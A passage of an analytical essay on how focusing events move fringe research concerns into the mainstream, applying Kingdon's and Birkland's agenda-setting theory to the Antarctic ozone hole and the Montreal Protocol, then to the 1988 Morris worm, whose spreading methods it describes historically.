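# Focusing events that turned fringe research concerns into mainstream priorities

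## What a focusing event is and how to test its effect

A focusing event is a sudden event that draws attention to a problem and pushes it up an agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, in a book on why governments take up some problems and ignore others. Earthquakes, oil spills, plane crashes and terrorist attacks are the usual examples. Many studies now examine how such events affect the attention of officials and the public, and whether laws change afterward.

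In a common story about research, colleagues ignore or mock a fringe concern for years, and it becomes respectable soon after a dramatic event. People tell this story about the hole in the ozone layer, the Morris worm that spread through the early internet in 1988, the study of asteroid impacts, and the investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. They also tell it about AI safety, which is research on preventing misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable AI systems.

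When a research concern becomes mainstream after an event, the timing alone cannot show that the event was the cause. The field may already have been growing, in which case it might have become respectable a few years later anyway. Or the event may have produced a burst of headlines that faded, while something slower, such as a new data set, made the field respectable. Political scientists have spent forty years on the equivalent problem for governments, and both their concepts and their mistakes are useful here.

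### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon worked from interviews with people who made health care and transportation policy in the United States. He borrowed from the "garbage can model", an earlier theory of organisations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist side by side and meet in ways that are hard to predict. He pictured policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently.

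The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. Some come to their attention through an indicator, a measured quantity such as the unemployment rate or a disease rate. Others do so through feedback on existing government programmes or through a focusing event. The policy stream holds proposals that analysts, academics, officials and lobbyists develop, often with no immediate prospect of adoption. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and the national mood.

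Kingdon's term "policy window" refers to the occasional short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that has been promoting a solution and ties it to the problem when the window opens. A good deal therefore has to be in place before an event can matter. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, gives the USA Patriot Act as an example. The attacks of 11 September 2001 supplied the problem and a willing Congress, which passed the act within weeks. The political right had wanted many of the act's provisions, perhaps most, for years.

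Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for three different things. The first was a crisis or disaster that pushes everything else off the agenda. The second was a symbol that suddenly catches on, as when the CAT scanner, then a new and expensive machine, came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. The third was a policymaker's personal experience, such as an illness in the family. Kingdon thought that symbols reinforce what people already vaguely sense and do not set agendas on their own. People had sensed that medical bills were growing before the scanner gave them a concrete example.

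### Birkland's narrower definition

Thomas Birkland did more than anyone to make this loose idea measurable. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. For this comparison he limited the idea to crises and disasters, because symbols and personal experiences have no clear time and place. He then set out the conditions for what he called a "potential focusing event", and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote them in full in *During Disaster*.

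A focusing event has to be sudden, so nobody can plan a campaign around it in advance. A hurricane gives a few days' warning and an earthquake gives none. The event also has to be relatively rare, since frequent events may stop attracting attention. It has to do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, so a near miss can qualify.

The harm, actual or potential, has to fall on a definable area or community of interest. Concentration makes harm more visible: a plane crash gets far more attention than the same number of deaths spread over many car accidents, although flying is safer. Finally, policymakers and the public have to learn of the event at virtually the same time, which leaves officials and industries no head start in deciding how to present it. (The release of ChatGPT is a doubtful fit, since it was a product launch and did no sudden, concentrated harm.)

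Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell on the day how much an event will focus attention. That becomes clear only afterward, and he argued that the effects show within about two years, though he admits that some come and go faster and others take much longer. The limit is still useful because without it, people may credit an event with everything good that happened in the next decade. Two years is short for research, since a student who starts a doctorate because of a disaster will not have finished it by then. Later changes may therefore count too, but only if someone can trace them back to the event.

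Timing also matters because public attention may not last. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that most domestic problems in America suddenly become prominent, then soon fade from attention while still largely unresolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle. It begins with a "pre-problem" stage, when some experts may already be alarmed but the public is not. Fringe research concerns are usually at this stage. The public then discovers the problem with alarm and becomes enthusiastic about solving it, grows aware of what a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest, leaving the issue in a quiet "post-problem" stage.

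Public attention can have lasting effects even after it fades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) reports that organisational activity peaks during or immediately after the peak of public concern. An office or grant programme founded in that period may continue long after the newspapers move on. Birkland was more optimistic than Downs about this, and thought an event could change institutions and attitudes for the long term.

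In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy area, but that the effect varies with the kind of event and how the policy community is organised. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a recent review of this literature, Signé (2026) concludes that the same event can have different effects depending on how clear its causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use it.

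### What Birkland changed his mind about

By 2019 Birkland had come to regard the early version of his theory as too mechanical. In that version, an event brings out information about causes, the range of plausible explanations narrows, and policymakers learn what they need to fix. But in an area where accidents are common, one more may add hardly any information, and a truly shocking event can multiply explanations instead of reducing them.

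After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, music, lax parenting and a lack of money for prevention programmes, among other things. Congress legislated on two matters within its powers, imposing harsher criminal penalties and funding school security and violence prevention. Much the same happened in aviation after 11 September. The hijackers had exploited weak passenger screening and cockpit doors that did not lock. The debate covered both, but also bomb detection, checks on airport staff and other measures. Specialists had been discussing most of these additional measures for years, and the method of attack was not new to them either.

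In Birkland's revised view, focusing events can help break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but they do not create new politics and policies by themselves. An outsider can check this claim. If an event broke a deadlock, there should be a record of a proposal that had stalled before the event. If it sped up a trend, the trend should be visible in earlier years and steeper afterwards. If there is no evidence of either, the revised theory is wrong about that case or the event had less effect than people think.

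### Large shocks and small changes

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a clear case of a focusing event breaking a legislative deadlock. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. According to Birkland, public anger over the spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990.

The setting added to the spill's impact. Television showed oiled birds and sea mammals in what viewers thought of as untouched wilderness, and Birkland suspects that the same spill near an industrial port would have been seen as just more environmental damage. After the spill, environmental groups testified in Congress more often and were more likely to name particular spills, while oil industry representatives testified less often and preferred to talk about oil spills in general.

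The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, ten years earlier, has at least as big a reputation. Part of the fuel in one reactor melted. The American nuclear industry was already declining by then, although many people believe the accident caused its collapse. Birkland relies on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who traced how the image of nuclear power changed over the 1970s from cheap and safe to risky. They found that by 1974 the closed circle of officials and members of Congress who had promoted the industry had already broken up, and civilian nuclear power was effectively dead.

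The accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, so industry representatives were willing to discuss it in Congress, where they presented it as a success for their backup systems. The accident may have hastened the decline in plans for new plants, but it did not start that decline. Anyone who looked only at the fact that plans shrank after the accident would get the cause wrong.

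Commentators and academics were quick to call the COVID-19 pandemic a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, checked it against each of Birkland's conditions. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the first known community spread in the United States came only in late February. The pandemic was also not limited to one area or community, and policymakers and the public did not learn of it at the same time. American health authorities had begun organising their response by the first week of January, while widespread news coverage began in February and March.

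COVID-19 still took over the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues modelled how case counts from several disease outbreaks since 1995 affected mentions in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times*, and COVID-19 had by far the largest effect on both. Congress passed eleven related laws between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. These laws funded relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, but none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. The data stop in autumn 2020, well short of Birkland's two years, so they don't show how much reform came later. They do show that passing many laws is poor evidence that a government has dealt with the underlying problem.

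The pandemic also made it harder to separate events from indicators. DeLeo and colleagues now place the two on a continuum, because case counts that rise fast enough can draw attention much as a disaster does. They add that a single event tends not to open a window, and that windows open more often as experience of a problem accumulates. Kingdon had noticed something similar in his interviews with transportation experts, where every mention of air accidents came in 1979, after two dramatic crashes within about a year. A second crash so soon after the first can make an apparent fluke look like a trend.

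All of these are single cases, and one can always find another that points the other way. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested the "disaster-reform hypothesis" on 85 countries. Governments had scored their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk. The researchers compared the scores for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015 to see whether countries that had suffered more than usual from natural disasters in the first period improved more in the second.

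The relationship between countries' exposure to disasters and the improvement they reported was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, whether the researchers counted disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Japan, which suffered the Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami in 2011, reported no change. Chile, whose losses were also far above its long-term average, reported the second-largest improvement of any country.

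Of the 85 countries in this study, 63 reported better policies in the second period. So a historian who picked a badly hit country and looked for reform afterwards would have had a good chance of finding some and would have credited the disaster. Only the comparison with less badly hit countries shows that reform was common everywhere, so reform after a disaster does not prove that the disaster caused it. However, the governments graded themselves, and an average over many ordinary floods and storms does not rule out that one exceptional shock transformed one country.

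Birkland concedes that scholars of focusing events tend to study policy areas prone to disaster, and so may in effect be choosing their cases by the outcome. The problem is worse for the ozone hole, the Morris worm, asteroid impacts and COMPAS, which people remember because the concern became mainstream. Hardly anyone writes the history of a shock that left a concern on the fringe. The famous cases can therefore show how an event contributed and what else was needed, but not how often events have this effect.

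### Government agendas and research communities

The studies above are all about governments. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis point out that Kingdon developed his framework for agenda-setting and other scholars extended it to later stages such as decision-making and implementation. They also report a common complaint that people who use the framework share its vocabulary but not its definitions.

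Signé describes newer versions of the theory in which getting an issue onto the government's agenda is one step and turning it into law is another, with its own obstacles. Agreement between several governments after a shock depends on further conditions. Attention can also reach only part of a subject. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that public discussion of AI on social media influenced policymakers' agendas when it concerned economics, but not when it concerned ethics.

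Legitimacy within a research community is a different outcome from a place on the government's agenda. A concern is legitimate when mainstream researchers can work on it, publish on it and get funding for it without losing standing. Congress can hold hearings on a problem that most researchers consider silly, and a field can flourish for years without producing any legislation. Legislators and officials control the government's agenda, while reviewers, editors, hiring committees and funders control what counts as respectable research.

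There is no reason to expect legislators and reviewers to react to a shock in the same way. A frightening event gives legislators a reason to act at once, but reviewers still want a well-posed question, a method and some evidence, none of which fear provides. An event might help research more if it leaves data that other people can analyse, or a concrete example that makes an abstract worry easier to study. The usual measures of agenda-setting (bills, hearings, newspaper stories) would miss that effect.

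The two outcomes reinforce each other. Official attention can lead to grants, which bring in people who would not otherwise have risked their careers on the subject. A respected field can in turn supply ready solutions for Kingdon's policy stream. This makes the two outcomes easy to confuse, especially when both change within a few years.

### Five test questions

With concepts this loose, it helps to put the same questions to every case and to decide beforehand what would count as an answer.

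1. What research and institutions existed before the event? Relevant evidence includes papers, working groups, stalled bills and official reports dated before it. If Birkland is right, an event that had a large effect will usually have found a good deal of this waiting.

2. What did the event reveal that was new? It may have been new to specialists, or only to everyone else. The method of the September 2001 hijackers astonished the public but not the experts in aviation security. An event of that kind can move attention and money without adding much knowledge, whereas an unexpected measurement may change the experts' own minds.

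3. What changed within two years, and through which channel? The channels to check are money, institutions, data, people and venues, where venues means the journals, conferences and hearings in which work on the problem can appear. A new grant programme with a date and a budget is better evidence than a rise in news coverage. Changes after the two years need a documented link to the event.

4. What would probably have happened without it? Nobody can rerun history, so the answer is always a judgement, but some judgements are better than others. One can extend the earlier trend, as Baumgartner and Jones's history allows for nuclear power. One can also look for decisions that were already in preparation, for other causes at work in the same years, or for a comparable country or field that had no such shock.

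5. Did the research field move, or only policy? New laws and hearings do not answer this. Evidence about the field would be established researchers who took up the subject, journals that began to accept it, posts and grants that had not existed before, and critics who changed their minds. The dates matter here as well, since a field that became respectable before the event cannot owe its respectability to it.

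## The ozone hole, 1974 to 1990

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, and most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly ten to fifty kilometres up. It is scarce, but it absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which can damage DNA and cause skin cancer.

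The gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers liked them because they don't burn, aren't toxic and hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland realised that this stability was the problem. In his testimony to the US Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) explains that almost all other gases break down or rain out in the lower atmosphere. CFCs do neither, so they drift slowly up into the stratosphere, where the radiation is strong enough to break them apart and release their chlorine.

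Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, had theorised a year earlier that free chlorine could destroy ozone over a period of decades. They had been studying the exhaust of NASA rockets and had no particular interest in spray cans. The basic cycle has two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen behind. The ClO then reacts with a free oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms form an oxygen molecule and release the chlorine, which can then destroy more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules this way before it leaves the stratosphere, so a few parts per billion of chlorine could matter.

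### The state of the subject in early 1985

Industry and many scientists attacked the hypothesis, but the federal government took it seriously. According to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, Congress began hearings before the end of 1974, and a White House task force under President Ford called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern". American consumers stopped buying aerosol deodorants and hair sprays. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate, without waiting for proof, any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health. The United States banned CFCs from most aerosols in 1978.

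*Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the Canadian institute IISD, lists the American ban among the actions countries took after the discovery of the ozone hole, but the ban came seven years before the discovery. Mistakes like this make an event look more influential than it was.

International work was also under way. The United Nations Environment Programme adopted a plan for ozone research in 1977 and decided in 1981 to draft a treaty. In 1984 NASA and the American atmospheric agency NOAA, with several international partners, started an assessment of what was known about the stratosphere. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year and produced three volumes of nearly 1,100 pages. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research, monitoring and the exchange of information, but they could not agree on limits for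 CFCs. The paper that announced the ozone hole appeared two months later.

Ozone depletion was an established subject with its own treaty, but it had lost much of its urgency. The National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 5–9 percent in 1982 to 2–4 percent in February 1984, according to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Newspapers in several countries ran very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985. In Downs's issue-attention cycle, the stage of public alarm came in the mid-1970s, and by 1984 the issue looked "post-problem".

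### The measurements at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since the late 1950s, in a programme that was not designed to detect damage from CFCs. Observers took the measurements from the ground, not by balloon as Benedick says, using a Dobson spectrophotometer, which measures the ozone overhead by comparing the strength of sunlight at different ultraviolet wavelengths.

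Jonathan Shanklin joined the survey in 1977 and had the job of digitising a backlog of handwritten data sheets covering the 1970s. According to Science in School (2014), he drew a graph for an open day in 1983, when the press was worried about spray cans, to reassure visitors that ozone had not changed. The values for the year as a whole had not changed, but the spring values seemed to be dropping.

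His boss, Joseph Farman, was not convinced, and he explained why in Norton's *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999). The instrument had been in Antarctica for years and might have drifted. October was also a bad month to look for a trend. Each winter a ring of winds, the polar vortex, seals off the air over Antarctica, and when it breaks up in spring, ozone-rich air pours in. The date of the break-up varied by weeks, so October averages varied from year to year even without a trend. In the 1970s Farman had looked for trends in the calm late-summer months instead, and found only noise. He had no theoretical reason to check other months, because chemists expected the damage to appear first over the tropics.

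In November 1984 he called in his colleague Brian Gardiner on a Sunday, and they reworked the most reliable readings, those taken in direct sunlight. For about the first eighteen years of the record, ozone levels had been roughly the same after the polar night as before it. Now they were far lower after it, and dropping further each year. Readings from later in the season looked fairly normal, as did routine tests with standard lamps, which a faulty instrument would have failed. The group submitted its paper on Christmas Eve.

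Benedick says the British hesitated because the findings seemed too fantastic. Farman gave less dramatic reasons. He wanted to rule out an instrument fault, had other work, and admitted to some laziness. He also thought the delay had helped, because by the time he looked properly, the loss was so large that he didn't need statistics to show it.

In May 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin) reported the decline and suggested that chlorine was responsible. Benedick puts the loss at about 40 percent of the 1960s level. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, 1986) gives 30 percent for the Octobers of 1980 to 1984. The loss was growing every year, so the figure depends on which springs one compares.

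ICI, a chemical company that made CFCs, saw the paper before publication and told Farman that bringing CFCs into it was bad science. He more or less agreed but left them in because he could think of nothing else that had changed in the Antarctic atmosphere.

Then very little happened for about five months. Farman remembered a few people telling him the result was impossible. That autumn the American embassy rang to say a NASA scientist was on his way with satellite pictures.

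### Why the satellites had raised no alarm

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone worldwide since late 1978, so it should have detected the hole first. Benedick told the Senate that the computers processing its data automatically rejected readings far below what the models predicted. The story has become a popular warning against trusting software too much, but NASA's scientists have spent decades trying to correct it.

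According to Bhartia and McPeters (2018) in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, the software calculated ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units (the usual measure of the ozone overhead). It flagged readings far outside that range as unreliable but kept them in the data.

Processing ran almost nine months behind, so the team did not reach the October 1983 readings until June 1984. They noticed the burst of flagged readings within hours and checked them against data from the ground station at the South Pole. The station reported normal ozone, about 300 units, while the satellite showed less than 180. The South Pole figures were wrong because the observers had used the wrong wavelengths. Readings from Halley Bay could have settled the matter, but the British did not send them to the world archive. Farman saw little point in circulating raw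 data before anyone had checked it.

Reliable readings from the South Pole arrived in October 1984 and agreed with the satellite data. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague, and at the conference in August 1985 it showed the first map of the hole.

The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim heard the parable so often that he wrote to NASA for the facts. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) prints the reply from Richard McPeters. McPeters traced the myth to a television interview in which a colleague, who had not been working on ozone processing at the time, gave a wrong answer.

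These accounts come from people defending their own work, and Farman never believed them. In an oral history quoted by a reader of RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, he said that NASA had flagged about 70 percent of the October data and nobody was looking. The best evidence against him is the conference summary, which the team submitted five months before his paper came out. The software did set the low readings aside, as Benedick says, but that does not explain the silence.

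Poor communication explains more of the delay in recognizing the ozone hole. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether the satellites could confirm his low values, but his letter reached a group that worked with balloons. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984, and hardly anyone noticed. His station lacked a long continuous record, so he could show that ozone was low but not that it had been falling for years.

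### What the models had left out

The models behind the reassuring forecasts treated the atmosphere as a single column of air at 30 degrees north. Farman and colleagues complained that people accepted the results as global estimates by default. The models predicted that most of the damage would occur near 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose, and that total ozone would fall by only about 1 percent per decade. Scientists did not expect to detect the loss for ten years or more.

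They had also considered mainly reactions between gases. Most chlorine in the stratosphere sits in two compounds that leave ozone alone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. As gases these two hardly react with each other. Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986 that they do react on the surface of cloud particles, which form in the stratosphere only in extreme cold:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

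The nitric acid stays in the particles, which removes nitrogen compounds that would otherwise convert the chlorine back into inactive forms. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up in the dark. When the sun returns in spring, light splits it into single atoms, which begin to destroy ozone at about 1 percent a day, according to Seabreeze's *Twenty years since the discovery of the Ozone Hole*. This explains why the hole forms in spring and over Antarctica, since the Arctic stratosphere is usually warmer and has fewer of these clouds.

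Farman's group had identified the right culprit and recognized that cold was important, but the mechanism they proposed relied on reactions between gases. Farman later conceded that it could have explained an ozone loss of 10 or 15 percent, but not 30 percent.

Two other explanations remained credible for a while: ozone-poor air rising from below, and the solar cycle. Farman thought his data already ruled out rising air, because winds and temperatures over Antarctica had not shifted. Shanklin pointed out that the Halley record covered more than one solar cycle. Many specialists wanted direct measurements of the chemistry, which did not come until August and September 1987, when NASA flew instruments into the hole from southern Chile.

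### Did the hole produce the Montreal Protocol?

While the aircraft were still flying, governments met in Montreal and signed a treaty requiring industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. Thirty months earlier, the Vienna negotiations had ended without any limits. There are three main explanations for the change.

The usual account, which IISD repeats, is that the discovery of the ozone hole struck the world with fear and spurred countries on to the Montreal Protocol. A scholar who interviewed many of the scientists makes the case more carefully on the blog Klimazwiebel (2010). In 1985, the models were forecasting almost no global ozone loss, and few people had high hopes of turning the Vienna Convention into a binding treaty. The hole appeared at just that moment and "changed the whole game".

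Rowland coined the name "ozone hole" in 1985 and passed NASA's map of the hole to the *New York Times*, which printed it that November. When NASA's scientists wanted to use the name in a 1986 paper, the referees objected. In Kingdon's terms, the map was a symbol as well as evidence of a problem.

The dates fit this account but don't prove it. The diplomats at Vienna had already agreed to keep working towards a protocol on CFCs, so talks would have resumed anyway. The European Community had seen the same pictures and was still the main opponent of controls when negotiations opened in late 1986. The public was also less frightened than IISD suggests. In an American poll from the winter of 1987–88, when the pictures had been circulating for two years, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, behind contaminated tap water.

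Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives a very different account. He says most scientists considered the hole an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. He therefore describes the protocol as preventive action against a danger that was still theoretical. Bhartia and McPeters similarly write that the hole "arguably" did not directly influence the signing, though they have no doubt that it helped the public and policymakers accept the phase-out.

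The dates support Benedick here, because the expedition announced its preliminary results about two weeks after the signing, too late to affect the text. David Fahey, who took part in the flights, also says in Scientific American's *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb* that governments signed without knowing for sure what caused the hole.

But people can be alarmed by something they can't explain, and Benedick himself calls the hole "alarming". No model had predicted a loss of 40 percent, which was also a reason to distrust the models' reassuring forecasts for everywhere else. Benedick insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, so the hole would probably have played a small part in the official American case whatever the delegates privately felt.

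He also had a purpose in 2005, which was to urge senators to learn from the treaty how to act on climate change under uncertainty. That argument is stronger if the treaty came from foresight rather than fear. I would trust his account of what the negotiators argued, since he was there, more than his account of what motivated them.

Dialogue Earth credits technology. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. The American industry's lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before the formal talks. Once the companies expected to profit from replacements, they had much less reason to resist controls. Susan Solomon, the lead scientist behind the cloud theory, gives most of the credit to the American consumers who had abandoned aerosols a decade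 earlier, because falling demand forced companies to look for alternatives.

DuPont's patent was five years old when the Vienna talks failed to produce limits, so having a substitute was clearly not enough. Many other replacements came after the treaty. Benedick says its targets were at first beyond the best available technology, and companies rushed to find alternatives once they knew the market for CFCs would shrink. The industry's change of position in 1986 is better evidence for this explanation, but it came sixteen months after Farman's paper. Benedick attributes the change to the growing scientific consensus. The major assessment also came out in 1986, and nobody can separate its influence on the companies from that of the hole.

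The hole most likely sped up a negotiation that was already going to happen, in a country whose industry was able to give way. Shanklin himself came to a similar view. He thought the discovery had helped to conclude the negotiations, but he also listed the manufacturers' ability to make substitutes and the fact that nobody had to change their way of life.

The effect on events after Montreal is much clearer. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported its review of all the earlier measurements and the expedition's results. It found that CFCs and related compounds had caused the Antarctic loss, and that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by a small but significant amount between 1969 and 1986.

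The models used at Montreal had predicted neither result, so they were probably underestimating future losses as well. Chlorine in the stratosphere stood at three parts per billion and was rising. Scientists now calculated that the hole would be permanent if chlorine stayed at that level, and that it had to fall to about two parts per billion for the hole to close. Halving CFC use could not achieve that, because the gases last for decades. DuPont called for a complete phase-out, and in London in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

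The hole contributed directly to this. It led to the expedition that identified its cause, and the cause showed that the treaty was too weak. Even without the hole, the northern losses would have been a reason for tighter limits, but they were small and would hardly have justified such a quick total phase-out.

### What changed in the research

Scientists reacted sooner and more strongly than the diplomats. Before 1985, researchers had been looking for a tiny global decline high in the stratosphere. Within about a year of Farman's paper, the field's leading chemists were working on Antarctica, and reactions on cloud surfaces had become a central question.

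Some sceptics also changed their minds. Farman recalled that one of the paper's referees first called the result impossible, then said it had better be published in case it was true. A group at the British weather service did not believe him when he presented the result early in 1985, and he thought two of its younger members later regretted this.

The expedition is the best evidence of new money and equipment. NASA sent a converted U-2 spy plane and a DC-8 fitted out as a flying laboratory, and other teams launched balloons. *The 1987 Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment*, a NASA data atlas, records that satellite readings reached the base in Punta Arenas within hours. Three years earlier, the same kind of data had gone unprocessed for nearly nine months.

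Benedick claims, however, that in 1985 the British government stopped financing the Antarctic mission that had found the hole, and that American chemical manufacturers filled the gap because they wanted the uncertainty resolved. He infers that the government withdrew the money because it opposed controls.

The most lasting change was in how the field was organised. In hindsight, Farman was struck by how isolated everyone had been before 1985, including the members of his own small group. Afterwards he exchanged readings with the satellite team daily. The Montreal Protocol also set up permanent international panels to review the science and advise negotiators, which gave ozone research a standing role in policy. Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen in 1995.

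### The five test questions

1. What existed before? Nearly everything except an agreement to limit CFCs: eleven years of chemistry, an American aerosol ban, a global assessment in progress and a framework treaty. Ozone research was respectable already, so the hole rescued an issue that had gone quiet and did not bring one in from the fringe.

2. What did the event reveal? It revealed something new to the experts themselves, which is unusual for a focusing event. The models were wrong about the size, the place and the speed of the damage. The shock was also a product of research, and it depended on a long series of routine measurements that had seemed to show nothing. It fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event poorly, because the loss had built up over years and specialists knew of it months before the public did.

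3. What changed within two years? By May 1987 there was a new theory of polar chemistry, a satellite record that confirmed the loss, and a formal negotiation on CFCs. The expedition and the Montreal signing fall a few months outside the limit if one counts from the paper, and inside it if one counts from the picture in the *New York Times*. The 1990 phase-out is later still, but it has a documented link through the expedition and the Trends Panel.

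4. What would have happened without it? Without Farman's paper, very little would have been different, because NASA was due to present its map three months later. If there had been no hole at all, governments would probably still have agreed on some limits, since the talks and the first substitutes already existed. I would expect those limits to have come later and to have been weaker, and a full phase-out by 2000 seems unlikely.

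5. Did the field move, or only policy? The field moved first. Its models, its main questions and its working habits all changed, and the findings that resulted then changed the treaty. The hole did not make ozone research legitimate, but it did turn a small predicted effect into a large one that researchers could measure every spring.

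## The Morris worm and the founding of CERT, 1970 to 1991

The Morris worm was a program that spread through the early internet in November 1988 and slowed thousands of computers almost to a halt. A worm spreads from machine to machine by itself, whereas a virus in the narrow sense needs someone to pass on an infected disk or file, though many people at the time called this one a virus. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes it as the first major cyberattack in American history. Within two weeks, it led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which became the model for hundreds of similar teams.

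The worm fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event much better than the ozone hole. It was sudden and unprecedented, it struck a single community, and officials learned of it at about the same time as everyone else. Researchers had already been studying computer security for almost twenty years, mostly for the armed forces.

### Security research before the worm

During the 1960s, computers became powerful enough for many people to use one at once. The Pentagon wanted to know whether such a machine could protect secrets from users who had no clearance to see them. A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded in 1970 that existing technology could not guarantee this. Officials kept the report classified for five years.

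In 1972 James Anderson wrote a study for the US Air Force that proposed a "reference monitor", a small, tamper-proof part of a computer system that checks every attempt to access data. He also described how an attacker could take control of a computer by making it copy data over its own instructions. Programmers now call this a buffer overflow, and the Morris worm used one sixteen years later. According to the National Academies' *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007), the Air Force noted in 1973 how easily people had broken into widely used systems, and *Fortune* magazine explained the danger to general readers a year later.

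By the 1980s computer security looked like a respectable field. The engineers' association IEEE began an annual symposium on security and privacy in 1980. In 1983 the Pentagon published the "Orange Book", which set criteria for grading computers by how well they controlled access to data. For the top grade, designers had to verify their design mathematically. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made a civilian agency, now called NIST, responsible for security standards for unclassified federal computers.

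Some researchers also studied programs that spread. In 1984 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, published experiments in which he had released a virus, with permission, on a shared Unix computer. He gained complete control within an hour in all five trials. The administrators responded by banning further security experiments on the machine.

Their reaction was typical of how practical security work fared outside the military. Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who became one of the best-known analysts of the worm, says in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that his advisors had told him there was no future in applied computer security research. His 1997 *One View of A Critical National Need* attributes this to the military, which paid for most of the research and mainly wanted to keep secrets. The journals and conferences created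 to publish that work did not readily accept other kinds. He adds that the military discouraged research in many practical areas for fear that someone would discover ways into government systems.

After the worm, Congress's audit agency, the GAO, interviewed many of the people who ran the research network. *Computer Security* (GAO, 1989) reports that managers at research sites "often are not very concerned with security". Many were scientists who looked after the computers part-time and resented the hours it took from their research. Users often let certain other computers connect to theirs without a password, because typing one was a nuisance. The Orange Book was not much help to the research sites, since the systems that met its strict requirements were physically isolated, and the internet was meant to connect people.

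Computer security was a fringe concern among most academic computer scientists and network managers, but defence researchers had taken it seriously for years. There was some concern in Congress too. GAO dates the request for its internet inquiry to 14 October 1988, so the chairman of a House subcommittee had apparently raised the subject nineteen days before the worm.

### A program that copied itself too often

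Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the worm on the evening of Wednesday, 2 November 1988. He released it through a computer at MIT that he had broken into from Cornell. His father, also called Robert Morris, was a senior computer security scientist at the National Security Agency (NSA).

The worm attacked two makes of computer that ran versions of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley. It had four ways of getting in:

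- The mail program, sendmail, had a testing feature that let people send it commands from a distance. Some suppliers had forgotten to turn this off.
- A program called fingerd, which gave out information about users, did not check the length of the requests it received. The worm sent one that was too long, and the excess overwrote part of the program with the worm's own code. This was the buffer overflow.
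- The worm guessed passwords. It tried variations on each user's name, then a list of 432 words that included "beethoven" and "wizard", then the computer's own dictionary.
- Once inside a local network, it moved to other computers that accepted connections without a password.

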